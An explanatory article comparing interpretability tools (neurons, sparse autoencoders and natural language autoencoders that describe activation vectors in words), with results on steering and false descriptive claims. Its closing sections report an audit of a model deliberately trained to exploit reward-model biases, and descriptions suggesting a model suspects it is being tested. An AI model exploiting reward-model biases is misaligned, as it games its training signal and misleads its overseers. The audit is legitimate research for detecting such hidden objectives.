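The result about weak activations comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 open models need per token if their loss may rise by at most 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. Across Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, or about 4,600 per layer in the largest model, which has 62 layers. An SAE for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had fewer than 300 active features per token. The comparison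 is rough, since the models differ and an SAE's reconstruction also increases the loss, but a few hundred features are much easier to read than several thousand neurons.

This work weakens the argument that researchers need SAEs because individual neurons are unreadable. Much of the evidence that they are unreadable came from receptive fields, and a neuron with a mixed receptive field can still have a single effect on the output. Using neurons also requires no extra training, and neurons can be useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did.

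A neuron with a simple effect on the output can still be a poor detector. Someone looking for discussions of hacking cannot use a neuron that is also active on the Gospels. An SAE might instead have one feature for password crackers and another for the New Testament. Many SAEs are also trained on the residual stream, the running activity vector to which every layer adds its output, which has no neurons to read instead. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is right, neurons could be the better unit for studying what a layer computes, and SAEs would still be useful for studying what the model stores between layers.

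### Describing a single vector in words

Features and neurons both need an explanation that holds for every text on which they fire. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this by describing one activity vector at a time. Their method uses two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activity vector h and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The reconstructor reads only z and tries to recover the vector. Training makes the average of

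‖h − R(z)‖²

small, where R(z) is the reconstructor's answer. This is the same goal as an SAE's, except that a piece of text takes the place of the list of active features.

The loss doesn't require z to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each vector. The system then explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the vectors, and further training raised this to between 60% and 80%. To check whether the descriptions contained a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

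In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 is about to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description of the vector at the line break mentions a rabbit several times, before the model has written the word. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to "mouse" and its equivalents, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activity. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering worked only about half the time.

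This method doesn't use a receptive field, so nobody has to collect passages or judge which ones are typical. But it also provides no set of activations for calculating specificity or sensitivity. The main way to check a description is to compare its claims about the input text with the text itself. Many of these claims are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training.

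These checks cover only claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested, for example, can't be checked against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for indirect support by making prompts more realistic, and signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed at the same level. They warn that the verbalizer is itself a language model and could infer things that the vector does not contain. They also can't tell which part of a vector led to a given statement. An SAE feature's activation comes from a simple calculation with known weights, so it leaves less room for invention, even if the feature's name is wrong.

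They also compared the two methods in an audit, where an AI agent had to find out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku had odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. Researchers had trained the model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, the systems that grade a model's answers during training, and then taught it to exploit those biases. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find this cause without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for reward-model bias in general. The comparison slightly favored the natural language autoencoder. Neither tool was trained on the invented documents, but the natural language autoencoder began as a copy of the model that had already learned them.

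The choice of layer also matters. Descriptions from autoencoders for a later layer of the same model covered particular biases but never mentioned reward models. Each vector takes about 500 tokens to describe, and the researchers consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An SAE can process every token with much less computation, so it remains more practical for finding every place in a large text collection where the same thing occurs.
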